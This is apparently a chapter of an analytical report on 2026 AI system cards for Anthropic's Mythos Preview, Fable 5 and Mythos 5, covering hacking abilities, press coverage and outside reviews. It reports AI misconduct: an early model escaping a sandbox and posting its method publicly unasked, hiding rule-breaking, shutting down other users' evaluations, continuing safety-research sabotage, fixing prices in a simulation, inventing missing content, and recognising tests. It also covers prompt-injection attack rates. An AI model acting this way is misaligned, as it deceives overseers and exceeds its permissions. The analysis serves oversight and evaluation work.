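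Failures also vary in how much they matter. A programmer whose agent writes faulty code can run the tests, discard the result and try again, so the model's best result over several tries matters most to her. A man who photographs his pills and asks a chatbot to count them gets one answer, and he may not notice if it is wrong. If both used GPT-6 Luna, she could truthfully report that it solves nearly everything within a few tries, even though he could not rely on it. They would be wrong only if she concluded that it could be trusted to count his pills, or if he concluded that it could not write her code.

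Journalists often make the same mistake, because an AI proving a famous theorem and an AI miscounting a row of mugs both make good stories. Better models will probably not end the disagreement. Kelly and colleagues expect people to count more tasks as basic as models improve, eventually including mathematics and programming that most people find hard. People may then complain that AI is unreliable at work that no chatbot could do when GPT-5 came out.

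## Claude Mythos Preview: a system card for an unreleased model, 2026

Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld the model from the public, mainly because it was so good at hacking. Unlike GPT-5, which anyone could try in ChatGPT, it was available to hardly anyone, so journalists and critics had to judge it from the card, a launch announcement and a technical blog post, all by Anthropic. Some treated the model as an emergency and others as a publicity stunt. Outside evidence later showed that it was a real advance at finding and exploiting software flaws, though the most alarmed coverage had claimed more than anyone knew in April.

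### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic reported a "striking leap" in benchmark scores over Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model until then. With little human guidance, Mythos Preview could find zero-days (flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about) in major operating systems and browsers, and in many cases build working attacks that used them. Because these skills could help attackers as well as defenders, Anthropic gave access only to organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

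The card's chapter on hacking is just seven pages long. The model solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public hacking benchmark, on each of ten tries. Another test gave the model crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview reliably turned some of them into attacks, but nearly all its successes used the same two flaws, and the test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that normally contains such attacks. Anthropic also reported that outside testers found the model could not complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment or find a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

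Anthropic nonetheless judged that catastrophic risks remained low. That judgement covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not hacking. In a footnote, Anthropic stated that its decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", referring to the company's safety policy.

Some of these judgements were less certain than the word "low" suggests. Anthropic concluded that the model could not yet dramatically speed up AI research, but it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model. Its technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that overall progress was less than twice as fast, because research also depends on computing power. In the first weeks of use, employees claimed several times that the model had made a major research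 contribution by itself. Anthropic checked and found that each contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or of a different kind.

Anthropic corrected the card the next day. It removed the misattributed quotation, fixed two model names, and renamed an internal index that readers could confuse with a public one. It also updated the findings of Eleos AI Research, an outside group that had assessed the model's welfare, to match the group's latest report. None of these changes affected the claims about hacking or catastrophic risk.

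### The best aligned model and the riskiest

Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far "by a significant margin", but said it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released. The company compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up much harder climbs.

Both claims can be true, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an older model does something reckless in 10 of every million tasks, and each incident costs $1,000 to fix. A newer model does so in 3 of every million, but people trust it with more important systems, so each incident costs $10,000. The newer model then causes $30,000 of damage per million tasks, three times the older model's $10,000, even though it misbehaves less than a third as often.

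In Anthropic's own tests, which supplied most of the evidence for better behaviour, deceptive behaviour and successful misuse both fell by more than half compared with Opus 4.6. The evidence for the danger came largely from use inside the company, where Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. One version, asked to stop a single evaluation, also shut down similar evaluations belonging to other users. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, early versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it. Anthropic found no clear case of this in the final version.

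The incidents surprised Anthropic. It had reviewed the first version for 24 hours before allowing wide internal use, and its automated tests did not imitate the long sessions on networked computers in which the incidents occurred. This admission is more useful to an outsider than the claim of best alignment, because it shows that good results on such tests had not predicted how serious the model's mistakes in real use could be.

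### The email in the park

During a test, a simulated user told an early version of the model to try to escape from a sandboxed (sealed-off) computer and find a way to message the researcher running the test. The model did both. Anthropic added in a footnote that the researcher found out from an unexpected email "while eating a sandwich in a park".

The model had therefore followed instructions in escaping and in sending the email, and the escape shows what it could do when told to. But it also posted details of its method on several hard-to-find public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. Those posts are evidence of how it might behave unprompted.

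Anthropic also said that the sandbox was separate from the system that ran the model, and that the incident did not show that the model could reach its own weights, which it would need to operate independently of Anthropic, or that it could reach any of the company's internal systems.

Specialist readers noticed the passage on these incidents. A forum post titled *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* singled it out from a document "too long to present in full". Large outlets often led with other subjects. Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) mentioned 20 hours of psychiatry in its headline, although the psychiatrist's assessment takes up only about three pages of the card. Thomas Friedman's New York Times column was about hacking.

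Shorter retellings of the email left out important details. One version that circulated online claimed that nobody had told the model to do any of this, which made a test of its ability look like a rebellion.

Kirkovska's *Everything You Need to Know About Claude Mythos*, a summary on the website of the AI software vendor Vellum, gave a very different account. It said that someone asked the model to help plan an event, and that the model emailed a real park's administration office to reserve space. This appears to be a garbled version of the footnote, which mentions the park only as the place where the researcher was having lunch. Kirkovska listed the sandbox escape as a separate incident, so readers would not have known that the email was part of it. The summary made the email look unauthorised but made the incident sound much less serious, since reserving park space without permission is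 not a security problem.

The same summary said the card reported that Mythos had discovered unknown flaws in Firefox. But the card's Firefox test used crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, published its own results later in April, and these confirmed that Mythos had found unknown flaws.

### Emergency or publicity stunt

Friedman broke off from writing about the war with Iran to call Anthropic's decision a "terrifying warning sign". He warned that if such a tool became widely available, every criminal, terrorist organisation and country would be able to hack any major infrastructure system. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport quoted the column and argued that it had misled readers about what was new.

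Newport pointed out that researchers had worried about this use of language models for years. In a 2024 study he cited, GPT-4 exploited 87% of the known flaws it was given. Anthropic had already reported that Opus 4.6 found more than 500 zero-days, and it reported "thousands" for Mythos. On CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known flaws in real software, Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% and Mythos scored 83.1%. Newport called the improvement "solid incremental progress".

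He was right that the ability was not new, and many alarmed readers probably did not know that. The benchmark argument is weaker. A rise from 66.6% to 83.1% means the model failed about half as many tasks as before, and a score limited to 100% cannot show a very large improvement. CyberGym also does not test the skill that worried Anthropic most, finding unknown flaws and building attacks on them.

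The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, explained his doubts in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He argued that the test with sandboxing turned off was a proof of concept and not an immediate threat, that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of the same work "in a simplified preparation", and that the model was only incrementally better than its predecessors. He still thought the demonstration showed a need for better regulation and security.

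The first reason was correct about the Firefox test in the card, but it did not refute the wider claim, because Anthropic's technical blog post also described attacks that escaped browser sandboxes. Anthropic's own evidence on the third reason was uncertain. The company's combined index of benchmarks had recently risen between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the analysts divided the trend, and few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the new model precisely.

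Other criticism focused on motive. The Guardian ran a sceptical analysis on 12 April, and a passage quoted in the blog post *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel Prize in marketing* accuses AI companies of "doom trolling". According to the passage, companies that believe their products could cause a disaster are morally bound to stop building them, and those that don't must be issuing the warnings for some other reason, such as making their products seem powerful.

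This leaves out a third possibility. A company may believe that the danger is real and that rivals will build the same systems if it stops, and so decide that it does more good by continuing to build them and warning people. One can reject that reasoning as self-serving without concluding that the company is lying about the danger. The warning was good publicity, but that is little evidence of whether the model could do what Anthropic claimed.

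### Fort's test of smaller models

Much of the sceptics' case depended on a single experiment. Stanislav Fort founded AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code and gave it to eight small, cheap models. All eight spotted a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, was much harder, and one model fully worked it out while another got part of the way.

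Fort concluded that much of this ability was already widely available, and that the system built around a model matters more than the model. Fort acknowledged that the models had received the right piece of code, sometimes with a hint, and did not have to search a whole program or build a working attack. Fort also wrote that Mythos was "almost certainly" capable "to an outstanding degree".

Two days after Anthropic's announcement, Fort added a result that weakened the case for the small models. Someone had given one of them the repaired FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. Fort repeated the test with a range of models, and only one correctly classified the code as safe in all three runs.

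False alarms are a serious problem when a model has to search a large program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which 10 contain a flaw. If a model catches all 10 but also flags half of the safe functions, someone has to check about 5,000 warnings, of which only about 1 in 500 is right. Fort argued that a good surrounding system would filter out such errors, but this experiment did not test one.

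The older models did badly in a more realistic test. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a security tester, reports that the code-scanning company Semgrep gave models including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 tools and the files containing the two flaws, and told them to find vulnerabilities. None found either flaw, and they mostly failed even when Semgrep pointed them to the right function. AISLE later rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw using cheap models and a system that narrowed the search, but did not claim to have rediscovered the OpenBSD one this way.

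People citing one another also made the experiment look like more evidence than it was. Newport listed it twice, once under Fort's name and once as the work of the chief executive of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A reader pointed out in the comments that the executive had only been quoting Fort. Newport then cited the security expert Bruce Schneier, who reached a similar conclusion. Schneier questioned whether the model was a step change in *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, but his main evidence was AISLE's research, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, which adds that he apparently advises AISLE.

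### What independent tests found

The UK's AI Security Institute was able to test the model and did not sell a competing product. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles. Before April 2025, no model could solve any puzzles at that level. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%.

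The size of the model's advance depended on the test, and it barely stood out on easier puzzles. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* reported that it completed more than 85% of the institute's apprentice-level challenges, about the same as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6.

| What the test measured | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws (CyberGym, run by Anthropic) | 83% | Opus 4.6: 67% |
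| Average steps completed of 32 in the network attack (AI Security Institute) | 22 | Opus 4.6: 16 |
| Flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, of 41, that the model turned into a full takeover (ExploitBench) | 16 to 18 | GPT-5.5: 1 or 2 |

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* also cites the security company XBOW, which called Mythos "a major advance" in finding possible flaws, especially when it could read a program's source code. The essay concludes that Mythos was probably much better than other models at finding and exploiting unknown flaws, while GPT-5.5 was about as good at most other hacking tasks and considerably cheaper. This conclusion fits the evidence well and helps explain how sceptics pointing to benchmarks and defenders pointing to new bugs could both cite accurate results. It also fits Karpathy's point that the largest gains come in technical work that most people never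 see.

The AI Security Institute's results gave only limited support to Friedman's fears. Its simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended networks once given access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed to complete a second simulation that involved industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems before reaching that equipment, so the result did not show whether it could attack it.

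That limit did not last long. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported in mid-May that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the company simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. The increase from 3 successes to 6 on the company simulation could be luck, but no model had completed the industrial simulation before.

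The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* also reports that the institute had estimated in February that AI hacking ability was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded that trend. Their results are evidence against Newport's suggestion that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a few benchmarks, and they show that OpenAI was also making rapid progress.

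### Firefox and cURL

Reports from software maintainers carry more weight than simulations because maintainers have to decide whether each bug is genuine. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Mythos Preview. An earlier scan with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) presented the 271 figure as important new data in the debate over whether Anthropic was "just building hype". Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, called it "an extraordinary number".

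Mozilla ran the two scans at different times on different versions of the browser, so they were not a controlled comparison of the models. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* reported that the official list of security fixes had more than 40 entries, only three of which credited Claude. Many of the 271 vulnerabilities were therefore probably minor, though Mozilla may also have grouped several bugs under one entry.

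Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found every one of the flaws. This is consistent with Anthropic's claim that AI could surpass "all but the most skilled" people at this work, though sceptics could take it as a sign that nothing unusual had happened. Few organisations can afford to have such people read all their code. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, who argued that the flaws are "finite" and that defenders can now "finally find them all". His claim went well beyond the results, because one successful scan does not show how many flaws are left.

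In May, Mozilla said that the quality of AI bug reports had improved quickly. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Willison, 2026) quotes Mozilla as saying that, a few months earlier, such reports were mostly known as "unwanted slop" that looked plausible and wasted maintainers' time. The improvement matters as much as the number of bugs found, because false alarms were the main weakness of the small models in Fort's test.

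The sceptics' best real-world example was cURL, a widely used program for transferring data. A Mythos scan found one low-severity flaw, and the project's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, called the model "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". Other AI tools had already found a dozen or more flaws in cURL, though Stenberg conceded that those may have been easier to find. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that cURL does much less than a browser and is one of the most thoroughly checked open-source programs, so there was less left to find. The result is a good reason to doubt that Mythos would find hundreds of flaws in every program, but it does not invalidate the Firefox result.

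### Whether withholding the model made a difference

In the April system card, Anthropic wrote that it would use its findings to prepare the release and safeguards of later models, and that it planned to block prohibited hacking requests in models for general use. In June it publicly released Fable 5, a more capable successor with extra safeguards. The release was consistent with that plan, though this doesn't show that the safeguards were strong enough. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, instead took the release as a sign that the original alarm had been exaggerated, since a model supposedly too dangerous to release had gone on sale two months later with "some guardrails".

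By then, rivals had also partly caught up. Uren (2026) argued in late June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that freely available models had closed the gap. The same week, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks. Fort claimed in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that AISLE's system, which used widely available models, now matched Mythos at finding zero-days. Fort had an obvious commercial interest in the claim, but maintainers of the affected projects had confirmed the individual findings.

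Most companies may not have needed Mythos. In Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), the security executive Phil Venables said that firms without access could run GPT, Claude Opus or Gemini on their own code and find "a ton of vulnerabilities". His claim supports the practical half of Fort's argument from April, that defenders should start with the models they already had, but it doesn't show that those models could have done what Mythos did in Firefox. If the gap closed by late June, withholding Mythos gave its partners at most a few months' head start, which would still have been valuable to a team with 271 bugs to fix.

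Outsiders still cannot check several of Anthropic's claims. The company said the model had found "thousands" of serious flaws, but in April it could not publish most of them without helping attackers, so readers had to trust the total. The rates of misconduct come from internal records. Anthropic also attributed the model's unusually large improvement to human research, and acknowledged that this was the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly".

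The judgement that catastrophic risk was low is hard to check even in hindsight. No catastrophe followed, but if the true risk had been as high as 5%, there would still have been a 95% chance that nothing happened.

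## The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card: who reads 319 pages

Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, two months after the one for Mythos Preview. It is 319 pages long, 75 more than the earlier card. The text has about 580,000 characters, or roughly 97,000 words at six characters per word, including the space. Reading it all would take about six and a half hours at 250 words a minute, or nearly 11 hours at 150, which is probably a more realistic speed for pages full of statistics.

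Few jobs leave time for that. The cards for Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, all published between April and September, total 775 pages, or nearly 16 hours of reading at the faster speed. Nobody seems to have published readership figures for any of them. The available information about readers comes from the few who wrote about the cards, and they are unlikely to be typical.

### The known readers

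Specialist writers are the most visible readers, and even they skip parts. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz wrote that with 319 pages "you have to say 'okay sure'" at some point and move on. He said little about material that had barely changed since the previous three cards, left capabilities and model welfare for later posts, and left out most of the alignment scores.

Hostile readers can be more thorough. *Anthropic Fable*, a flyingpenguin blog post that likens the company's methods to those of the showman P. T. Barnum, says its writer read the whole "bloated" report so that others wouldn't have to. The blogger still concedes that the report is more consistent than the Mythos Preview card. *Behold Mythos!*, an item in an industry newsletter, lists what Anthropic left out, including the model's size and architecture.

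Other people look for one passage. One Hacker News commenter copied out the paragraph on hidden safeguards within an hour of someone posting Anthropic's card there. Anthropic had estimated that these safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Mowshowitz thought the secrecy would do more damage than the safeguards, because far more users would suspect that the company was quietly weakening their answers. Anthropic called the policy "the wrong tradeoff" and reversed it within 48 hours, so a small number of readers changed the product for many users who never opened the card.

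Rival companies also read each other's cards, at least to get the scores that Anthropic and others need for comparison tables. Regulators have reason to read them because the law now requires some of this reporting. Politicians probably learn about them mostly from summaries. In August, for example, a Norwegian state secretary sat on a panel that discussed a report containing one research institute's findings about this card.

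People also use AI models to read system cards. Fable's safeguards prevented Mowshowitz from asking it about its own card, so he asked Claude Opus 4.8 instead. His review of the September card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, advises confused readers to ask a chatbot. Anthropic had Mythos Preview compare a near-final draft of the alignment chapter with the company's internal discussions. The model judged the draft fair and accurate, but added that competitive concerns had limited the detail in a few places.

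That review draws on information no outsider could see, but it is not independent, since Anthropic built the reviewer, chose the question and published the answer. Even a careful reader can easily miss small details. Mowshowitz attributed the review to Mythos 5, but Anthropic had used the older model.

### What close readers found

The most alarming result Mowshowitz drew from the card came from a biology exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, which suggested to Anthropic that access to Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without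 AI.

Anthropic concluded that the model was still below CB-2, the higher of its two weapons thresholds, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. Mowshowitz thought the model had probably reached the level of danger the threshold was meant to identify.

The exercise is weaker evidence than it first appears. If expertise made no difference, generalists would take the top two places by chance about one time in five, so the result does not show that generalists do better. It does make a large advantage for specialists unlikely, but six teams are too few to rule out a moderate one. No team worked without AI, so the 72.5 days is only an estimate. To its credit, the card includes enough detail for readers to work this out.

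Mowshowitz also pointed out a fault that affects ordinary users more directly. When a prompt referred to something missing, such as an attachment the user forgot to include, Mythos 5 made up the content in 18% of test cases. The rate was 9% for Opus 4.8 and 6% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not mention this in the card's executive summary.

A third finding came from a simulated vending-machine business run by the testing company Andon Labs. Fable 5 was the only one of three competing models to propose fixing prices, and it went ahead after describing this as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". It refused to commit insurance fraud. Andon Labs argued, in a public comment that Mowshowitz quoted, that the model's moral limits depended on how easily others could detect its behaviour, not on how much harm it did. Mowshowitz called this a large red flag but warned against generalising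 from one example. The model had also noted that the customers were simulated, so the test is uncertain evidence of how it would run a real business.

Close reading can also show how a summary changes a finding. In the executive summary, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 remained "well below the capability level of our human engineers", and that METR's testing was consistent with this. METR's own statement, some 45 pages later, is more cautious. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It concluded only that the model was probably unable to "fully and reliably automate" research projects lasting several weeks. A model could fall short of that standard and still do much of an engineer's job. METR also said that a more confident answer would require more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

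The executive summary also mistakenly gave the risk from misalignment as "low", while the chapter on that risk gave it as "very low". Mowshowitz's review gave the correct rating. Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June, 16 days after publication. Until then, anyone who read only the summary would have been misinformed about one of the card's main conclusions.

### The review by Simula

The most systematic outside review was *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula. A team at Simula's Centre for AI Security and Safety, led by Michael Riegler, compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The team set out to judge the documents and did not test the models. Almost nobody could have tested them when the review appeared, because a US export-control order had barred foreign nationals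 from using either model and Anthropic had shut both down worldwide to comply.

Simula's main complaints were that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results and that Anthropic had reported declines in safety quietly, beneath a "reassuring headline". Simula named declines in the model's conduct towards safety research, its resistance to prompt injection and its handling of self-harm. It called this reporting the clearest sign that Anthropic had presented the model as better than the evidence showed.

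Simula also criticised the hidden safeguard, though its summary does not mention that Anthropic had withdrawn it. It said that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data, but still rated Anthropic above OpenAI and Google on disclosing contamination and comparing its model with competitors' models. Simula found similar declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and regarded the problem as industry-wide.

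The card supports the three complaints about safety to different degrees.

| Decline named by Simula | Mythos 5 | Earlier models | Executive summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotaging safety research | Continued sabotage already under way in 14% of cases; started none | Mythos Preview 2%, Opus 4.8 1% | Does not mention it |
| Resisting prompt injection | 6.5% of attacks in a browser succeeded with the safeguards then in use | Mythos Preview 2.0%, Opus 4.8 0.5% | Gives a record good result from a different test |
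| Handling self-harm | Responded appropriately in 54% of long conversations without a system prompt | Mythos Preview 70%, Opus 4.8 61% | Reports a decline |

Simula wrote that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. The figure comes from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, and the arithmetic is right, since 14% is seven times 2%. But the test measured only whether the model would continue sabotaging research after an opening, written by the testers, in which it appeared to have already started. When the institute gave it research tasks without such an opening, Mythos 5 did not sabotage any of them.

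Leaving out that condition, a mistake familiar from news coverage of the blackmail test, makes the result sound much more like a rebellion than it was. The institute still considered the increase noteworthy. It argued that a small misstep in real use could grow into a larger one, and that a model that tends to continue bad behaviour would then be harder to stop. Anthropic wrote in the card that it did not consider the result "actively dangerous", because the testers had supplied the start of the sabotage. The institute's concern seems reasonable, but the result is weak evidence of how often Mythos 5 would start such sabotage itself.

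Simula's complaint about prompt injection is stronger. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in a web page or file, hoping an agent will obey them instead of its user. The executive summary reports that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on an external test, where attackers given 100 attempts succeeded 4.8% of the time. It also correctly reports that the model ranked between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 in tests on coding and computer use.

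The summary omits the browser result. With the safeguards then in use, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 13 times as often as attacks on Opus 4.8. Anthropic had developed new safeguards that stopped every attack in the test, but was still planning to introduce them when it published the card. The card discloses all of this on pages 96 and 97. Someone deciding whether to let the model browse the web would have needed those pages, and would probably have been misled by the summary.

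Anthropic was most open about self-harm. It acknowledged "some regressions" in the executive summary and explained that changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model on its own chatbot site, had largely fixed them. With those instructions, Fable 5 responded appropriately in 96% of long conversations, up from 85% for Opus 4.8. Businesses that build products on the model do not get these instructions automatically. Without them, Fable 5 scored 58%, compared with 70% for Mythos Preview, though the margins of error are wide enough that the decline could be chance.

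Readers may also disagree about what the self-harm score means. Anthropic's experts objected, for example, to the model suggesting substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin in red marker, because clinicians disagree about whether this helps. Mowshowitz doubted that Anthropic's policy was right in every case and thought a score of 96% might be too high.

Simula was therefore right that the card's summary is more reassuring than its contents. The browser result is the main evidence for this, though Simula led with a weaker example. Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to the review.

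In August, Simula's *State of AI in Norway* advised organisations not to treat system cards as independent safety assurance, and to run their own tests before using a model for anything high-risk. Simula had tested 21 language models with a simulated user who kept insisting and rephrasing. Even the strongest model with open weights produced a critical failure in about one in five responses. Riegler said that models often answer correctly at first and then fail when the user persists, so a test with a single question makes them look safer than they are.

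Anthropic's results on self-harm show a similar gap. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5 gave a harmless answer to 99.67% of single risky messages, but its conduct was appropriate in only 54% of long conversations. "Appropriate" is a stricter standard than "harmless", which accounts for some of the difference. Still, the first figure alone would give a reader a very misleading impression of how the model treats a distressed person in a long conversation.

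### Results that outsiders cannot check

Simula's complaint about benchmarks is largely correct, and Anthropic admits part of it in the card. Mythos 5 scored 59.0% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, but some questions took longer than the one-hour limit for customers. Its scores on the longest version of GraphWalks, a test of reasoning over very long documents, came from problems too large for the public service to accept. Its best score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, was 93.3%, which required several copies of the model working together at considerable cost.

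A more basic obstacle is that only vetted partners could use Mythos 5. When Fable 5's safeguards detect a risky subject, they pass the work to Opus 4.8. This happened in 20.9% of attempts at one coding benchmark, where Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Mythos 5 scored 88.0%. Members of the public who repeated that test would partly have been testing an older model. Anthropic ran its tests of agents on Mythos 5 alone, and Mowshowitz wanted to know how the product people could buy would perform.

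Some of the scores came from outside companies. The coding company Cursor measured Fable 5 at 72.9% on its own benchmark, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran a physics benchmark on Mythos 5. The data company Surge AI reported that Fable 5 fully solved 29.8% of the tasks in a test on professional documents, but Anthropic got lower scores when it ran the test itself and could not explain the difference.

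One correction in the card shows why repeat tests matter. For about a year, Anthropic had measured how much its models could speed up the training of a small language model. In June it discovered that the results depended on which type of processor each run used. With the processor type held constant, Mythos Preview's speed-up was 61 times, not the published 42. Claude Sonnet 4.6's card had also printed the wrong number, 16.53 instead of 22.33, and the new measurement was 35.52.

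These errors understated the models' abilities and show that a figure reported to two decimal places can still be wrong by half. They did not change Anthropic's overall view that its models were improving rapidly, but outsiders would have struggled to find them because the test ran on Anthropic's own systems. The company deserves credit for reporting them.

### The STREAM comparison of 2025

Researchers had identified several of these weaknesses a year earlier. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reported tests of chemical and biological knowledge for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper used STREAM, a checklist of 28 criteria that McCaslin and others had drawn up for such reports. The criteria cover, for instance, how many questions a test contained, who graded the answers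 and how well human experts did.

For most tests, two of the three researchers judged each criterion separately and recorded their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, and they sent the results to the companies for comment. The method assesses only how tests are reported, so a bad test could score well if a company described it fully. It also excludes red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model, and trials that measure how much a model helps people.

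No report came close to satisfying the checklist. OpenAI met or partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its best-documented test. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. But 16 of the 23 criteria were met or partly met somewhere in the companies' reports, so each company could have improved a good deal by copying the others. None gave an example question, described in full how it had drawn out the model's abilities, or stated what evidence would have changed its conclusion.

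Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with older Gemini models, which showed that the new model had improved but not whether it was dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of six tests and roughly level on the others. One of these comparisons was unfair to the humans because they had taken a harder version of the test.

OpenAI reported that o3 had scored 59% on a virology test, the same as its predecessor, o1, when asked to choose one correct answer from a list. The test's makers later recommended asking for every correct answer. On that harder version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had hidden real progress in a dangerous subject.

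Missing details about elicitation cause a similar problem, because a low score may mean only that the testers, or the model, stopped too soon. When Anthropic repeated the training-speed test, for example, Opus 4.8 averaged a speed-up of 33 times, well below the 51 times of its predecessor, Opus 4.7. The records showed that Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one round of improvements, treating the result as good enough, though its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best. A reader who saw only the averages would have concluded that Opus 4.8 was less capable, but an instruction to keep going might have removed much of the gap.

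### Reviewers with inside access

Even careful readers cannot answer some questions from a public document. Anthropic wrote in the June card that AI was speeding up its research by much less than a factor of two, but that competitive reasons made it difficult to be fully open about how it measured this. METR received only "a small amount" of extra information for its review that month.

In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its employees'. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI's help with the research. In a separate review, it concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

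Readers without that access could hardly have discovered this. They still cannot check most of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but has no veto over them. The public is better off having the judgement of an organisation that does not sell the models, but it has to take much of it on trust.

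OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These embedded assessors each work within an agreed scope and publish their own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

According to Digital Market Reports, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. Robinson's complaint does not show that any particular system card was inaccurate. But people who write these reports know more about their weaknesses than outsiders do, so his complaint gives readers a reason to want confirmation from someone OpenAI does not employ.

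### Whether the cards will get better or worse

System cards are likely to become weaker evidence of safety, even if they stay long, because developers are running out of tests that their models fail. Mythos 5 exceeded the top human threshold on all but one of Anthropic's automated research tasks, and the company acknowledged that these tasks could no longer show that a model was below its danger thresholds. It relied instead on its employees' experience and on measures it would not publish in full.

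Models are also getting better at recognising tests. The AI Security Institute showed Mythos 5 pairs of transcripts, one from real use and one an imitation, and it identified the real one 84% of the time. Mythos Preview managed 72%, and guessing would give 50%. The institute warned that it could not be confident that good behaviour in its tests would carry over to real use. If AI speeds up research, details of how it does so become more valuable to competitors, which gives developers another reason to withhold them.

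Reporting would be much easier to improve. Publishing an example question or a human score takes little work, and the comparison by Reed and colleagues shows that companies could find many good practices in their rivals' documents. Legal duties make it harder to skip a card, and embedded assessors can contradict what a card says. Anthropic's response to the hidden safeguard suggests that complaints from a few attentive readers can get results within days.

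System cards will most likely describe their tests in more detail, even though the tests will prove less. Developers could at least make the summaries more reliable by putting the worst result on each subject beside the best. In the June card, this would have meant adding one sentence about the browser.

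## What studies of thousands of news articles show

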